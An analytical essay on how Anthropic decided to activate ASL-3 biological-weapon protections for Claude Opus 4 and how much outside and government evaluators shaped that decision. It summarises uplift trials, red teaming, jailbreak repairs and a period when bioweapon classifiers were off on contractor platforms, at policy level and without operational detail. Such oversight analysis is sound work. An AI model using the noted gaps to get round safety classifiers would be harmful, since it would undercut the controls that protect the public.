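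### Why Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made the main decision after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its leading model. That model had done somewhat better than earlier ones on harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if nobody had yet established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and wanted to start improving them in use.

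The ASL-3 threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make, obtain or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic switched on the protections because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It did not claim that the model had done so, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

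According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4, one internal team tested the model and wrote a report, a second team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Outside assessments were part of the evidence, but no government had a vote in the decision.

The card lists six kinds of biological test for the ASL-3 threshold.

| Test | Outside contributors | Mark set in advance | Opus 4's result |
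|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day planning trial | Deloitte | Acceptable up to 2.8-fold uplift, significant extra risk from 5-fold | 2.53-fold |
| Expert questioning | Deloitte | None, experts gave a judgement | Substantially more risk in parts of the process |
| Long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science | Below 50% is reassuring, above 80% is not | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | SecureBio | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the mark, as was the previous model |
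| Questions on biological weapons | Deloitte | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
| LAB-Bench questions | FutureHouse | Human level on all four sets used | Human level on three |

Opus 4's results conflict. It scored above the upper threshold on one of the two long virology tasks, but did slightly worse on the weapons questions than its predecessor, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Anthropic considered the scoring of those questions unreliable because it was done by hand.

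In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The internet group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Every plan contained at least one critical failure.

The uplift of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, so a strict reading of the trial would not have required stronger protections. But the groups were small. If the two margins are independent, the relative error of the ratio is roughly:

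√((13 ÷ 63)² + (13 ÷ 25)²) ≈ 56%

That puts the uplift between about 1.1 and 3.9, a range that includes the 2.8 mark but not the 5 mark. Anthropic therefore had good reason to say the result was too close to rule out the risk.

The published evidence and Anthropic's decision to act early are enough to explain why it switched on the protections. The evidence was mixed, and one virology score was above the upper mark. If every published test had been reassuring, a secret warning from one of the institutes would have been a natural explanation.

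### Whose evidence counted

Outsiders had helped build or grade all six kinds of test, so calling this "the developer's own evidence" is slightly misleading. Deloitte, a consultancy, contributed to four. SecureBio, a non-profit, contributed to two and had also advised Anthropic on how an attacker might use a model. Two other companies supplied participants for the planning trial.

Of the six, Deloitte's expert questioning was the most directly relevant to the decision. Its staff spent three days talking to the model, then reported on whether releasing it without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk. Governments claim a special advantage in this kind of judgement. Anthropic may have put the same question to the institutes in private, but it published only Deloitte's answer.

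The government tests appear in a short section near the end of the card. US AISI and UK AISI independently assessed Opus 4 before release for catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did not report what they found or whether it had changed anything as a result. It did promise both institutes a lightly redacted copy of its own capability report, which would let them check its reasoning in far more detail than the public could.

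Anthropic relied more on governments for risks outside biology. In 2025 it ran no chemical tests of its own, because it prioritized biology, and used analysis from the two institutes to assess chemical risk. For nuclear and radiological risk it relied on NNSA's tests, whose unpublished results informed the safeguards that Anthropic and NNSA developed together.

Anthropic had no chemical tests of its own for the government evidence to supplement. But it wrote that the new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons and that it was still considering whether to extend them to other kinds. The institutes may have found little chemical danger, or some that Anthropic thought its existing measures could handle. In either case, Anthropic first applied its strongest new safeguard to the subject in which it had the most evidence of its own.

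Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published four months later, again justifies the Opus 4 protections with the company's own evaluations and gives details of the planning trial. The post also says Anthropic benefited "immensely" from insights gained through voluntary work and pre-release testing with CAISI and UK AISI. It gives no examples of these insights, so readers cannot tell whether any of them affected the decision.

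The post also describes a small wet-lab study that Anthropic ran in 2024. Eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave no detectable advantage, and both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic drew no firm conclusion about uplift from so few people, but it took the groups' success as a hint that a lack of practical skill might protect society less than many experts believed. A company that wanted to avoid safeguards could have stressed Claude's lack of a detectable advantage instead.

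The best-known government evidence may have been stronger than Anthropic's. UK AISI's comparison of protocols written with and without a model appears to have been many times larger than Anthropic's trial, which had eight to ten people in each group. However, the institute did not publish it until December 2025, so Anthropic could have relied on it for Opus 4 only if the institute had shared the results privately at least seven months earlier.

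### What happened after the first decision

CAISI became more visible in Anthropic's biology results once the ASL-3 protections were in place. The biological tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, include a section called "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI". (Red teaming means attacking or probing a system as an adversary would.) The card for Opus 4.6 has a section with the same heading, which takes up less than a page.

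Both the placement and the subject differ from Opus 4, whose card kept the institutes' work apart from the biology results. For Opus 4, ASL-4 meant substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for example to design something new. Government specialists have a clearer advantage in judging that kind of help than in judging help for a beginner, because intelligence agencies study such programmes. If CAISI's findings have influenced a decision about biological capability, it was more likely the choice not to move up to ASL-4 than the switch to ASL-3.

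By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had divided the danger into two levels. CB-1 is the ability to help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 is the ability to help someone make new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, so it gave the model the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 was released in September, 16 months after Anthropic first switched on these protections, so its release is not evidence of what prompted them.

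Comparing new models with earlier ones also makes any government influence harder to trace. If CAISI had persuaded Anthropic to be more cautious about an earlier model, that caution would carry over to each later model the company compared with it, even if the later system cards did not mention CAISI.

OpenAI's September release of GPT-6 Astra also came too late to show whether government results decided when the company switched on biological safeguards, because OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" more than a year earlier.

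Anthropic also tightened its safeguards between these releases, again citing its models' ability. Its evaluations in 2025 had indicated that its models could not yet meaningfully help with dangerous biological research. Newer models could do more complex research, so the company restricted a much wider range of dual-use questions, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The 2025 finding does not contradict the precaution taken with Opus 4, which was about beginners and known weapons.

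Although Anthropic had switched on its biological classifiers elsewhere, it did not run them on the platforms where contractors rate and improve its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, from the company's August 2026 Risk Report, that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

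This gap lasted through the months in 2025 when government testers were attacking the classifiers. Testers who concentrate on breaking a filter can easily miss a channel where it is switched off. To find such a channel, they would need to audit how the company uses its models internally.

### SecureBio's review

In 2026 SecureBio, an organization outside both Anthropic and government, reviewed an unredacted report by Anthropic on the chemical and biological risks of its models. The report contained evidence that the public could not see. A reviewer with this access can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, ask the company to explain gaps, and publish an opinion without revealing the dangerous details.

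UK AISI and CAISI test the model itself, so they can discover something the company doesn't know. A reviewer who works from the company's report depends on what the company chose to test, but sees how the company weighed the results. A review is therefore more useful than another capability test for finding out why the company switched on a safeguard.

SecureBio has the expertise to serve as an outside reviewer. Its AI team tripled in size in 2025, and much of the team's work tested whether a model adds to someone's ability to do harm, beyond merely knowing biology (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *SecureBio AI*). But SecureBio is not completely independent, because it built or helped build some of the tests Anthropic used for Opus 4 and advised the company on likely threats. If one of those tests misses something, the people who made it may be badly placed to notice. A government reviewer would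 have less of a stake in the tests but would still depend on the company for access.

Outside reviews can also leave a public record. METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, on the danger from AI systems that automate AI research. It published two versions of its review, one based on the report it first received and one that anticipated changes to the public text. Each has an appendix on the review process and the differences between the versions, so readers can follow how METR's view and Anthropic's text changed during the exchange. Nobody has published anything similar about a government test for biological risk.

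Such reviews are not automatic either. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic's safety decisions, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. Outside scrutiny also remains uneven. Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that METR's findings were consistent with one of the company's own assessments, but it disclosed no outside assessment of the models' chemical and biological risk.

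### Did the developers decide on their own evidence?

On one reading, developers based their decisions on their own evidence, and the government tests were a supplement. Opus 4 fits this reading best. Anthropic committed to the safeguards before the model's tests were complete, published results that could justify the choice, and left the decision to its own executives. The o1 case also fits, since OpenAI released the model without discussing the institutes' findings.

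Under the precautionary rule, a developer acts whenever it cannot rule out a danger, so it needs much more evidence to leave a safeguard off than to switch it on. By May 2025, a government warning about Opus 4 would only have confirmed what Anthropic already planned to do. A very reassuring government result might have made more difference, because it could have helped the company argue for removing the protections.

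Some evidence also supports the other reading, that confidential findings shaped decisions more than the public documents show. Anthropic listed third-party assessments among the evidence for its decision on Opus 4, and it withheld some thresholds and results as sensitive. Government findings would be among the hardest to publish, particularly if they drew on intelligence about real attackers. A company might also leave them out because the institute had asked it to.

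The Opus 4 card contains one possible hint of such influence. Several outside testers, whom Anthropic did not name, told the company that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tried before. They could include a government institute, but Anthropic called them "red-teaming partners" and elsewhere listed these separately from its "pre-deployment evaluation partners", so the comment more likely came from a firm such as Deloitte.

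The strongest objection to hidden influence is that Anthropic has credited government testers when their work led to changes, as with the jailbreak that led it to restructure its safeguards. If a biological capability result had been equally important, the company would have had an obvious reason to mention it, because doing so would have made its precaution look better founded. But a jailbreak is safer to discuss once it no longer works, while a capability remains in the model, and describing it could tell an attacker what to ask for. Anthropic's silence about capability findings is therefore weaker evidence against hidden influence than silence about a repaired fault would be.

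The institutes probably did not cause Anthropic to switch on its biological classifiers in May 2025, though their results from earlier Claude models may have contributed to its general concern. They did supply the evidence on chemical risk, and their attacks improved the filters after developers had built them. Their influence on the decision for ChatGPT Agent is the most uncertain, because OpenAI could draw on a year of CAISI's capability tests but has published none of the results.

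### What would settle the question

The most useful documents would be the internal reports that executives based their decisions on, and records of when government findings arrived. For Opus 4, those reports are the testing team's capability report and the second team's criticism of it. If both reached the same conclusion before the institutes reported, the government results came too late to affect the decision. If a draft changed from "ASL-2 is enough" to "ASL-3 is needed" after a briefing from UK AISI, that would be strong evidence of hidden influence. A mention of the institute in the final version would be much weaker evidence, since a company can cite a result that only confirmed its view.

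Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the public edition of a longer internal report that contains more sensitive material and some preliminary analysis. Because the report argues that the safeguards were good enough, the full version would reveal more about government influence on their design than about the decision to activate them. Anthropic's later risk reports may be more useful for tracking repairs to the safeguards. One has a section on whether highly effective universal jailbreaks were available and how the company dealt with them.

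For ChatGPT Agent, the key documents would be CAISI's capability results from before July 2025 and OpenAI's internal case for the "High" classification. It would also help to know when OpenAI first planned to treat a model as High. If OpenAI had set that date before CAISI reported its results, the government's role would look small, as it does for Opus 4.

UK AISI and CAISI could also publish the date they gave a developer their findings, whether those findings were more or less worrying than the developer's own, and whether the developer changed its decision afterwards. An outside reviewer with access to the unredacted files, such as SecureBio, could confirm these details.
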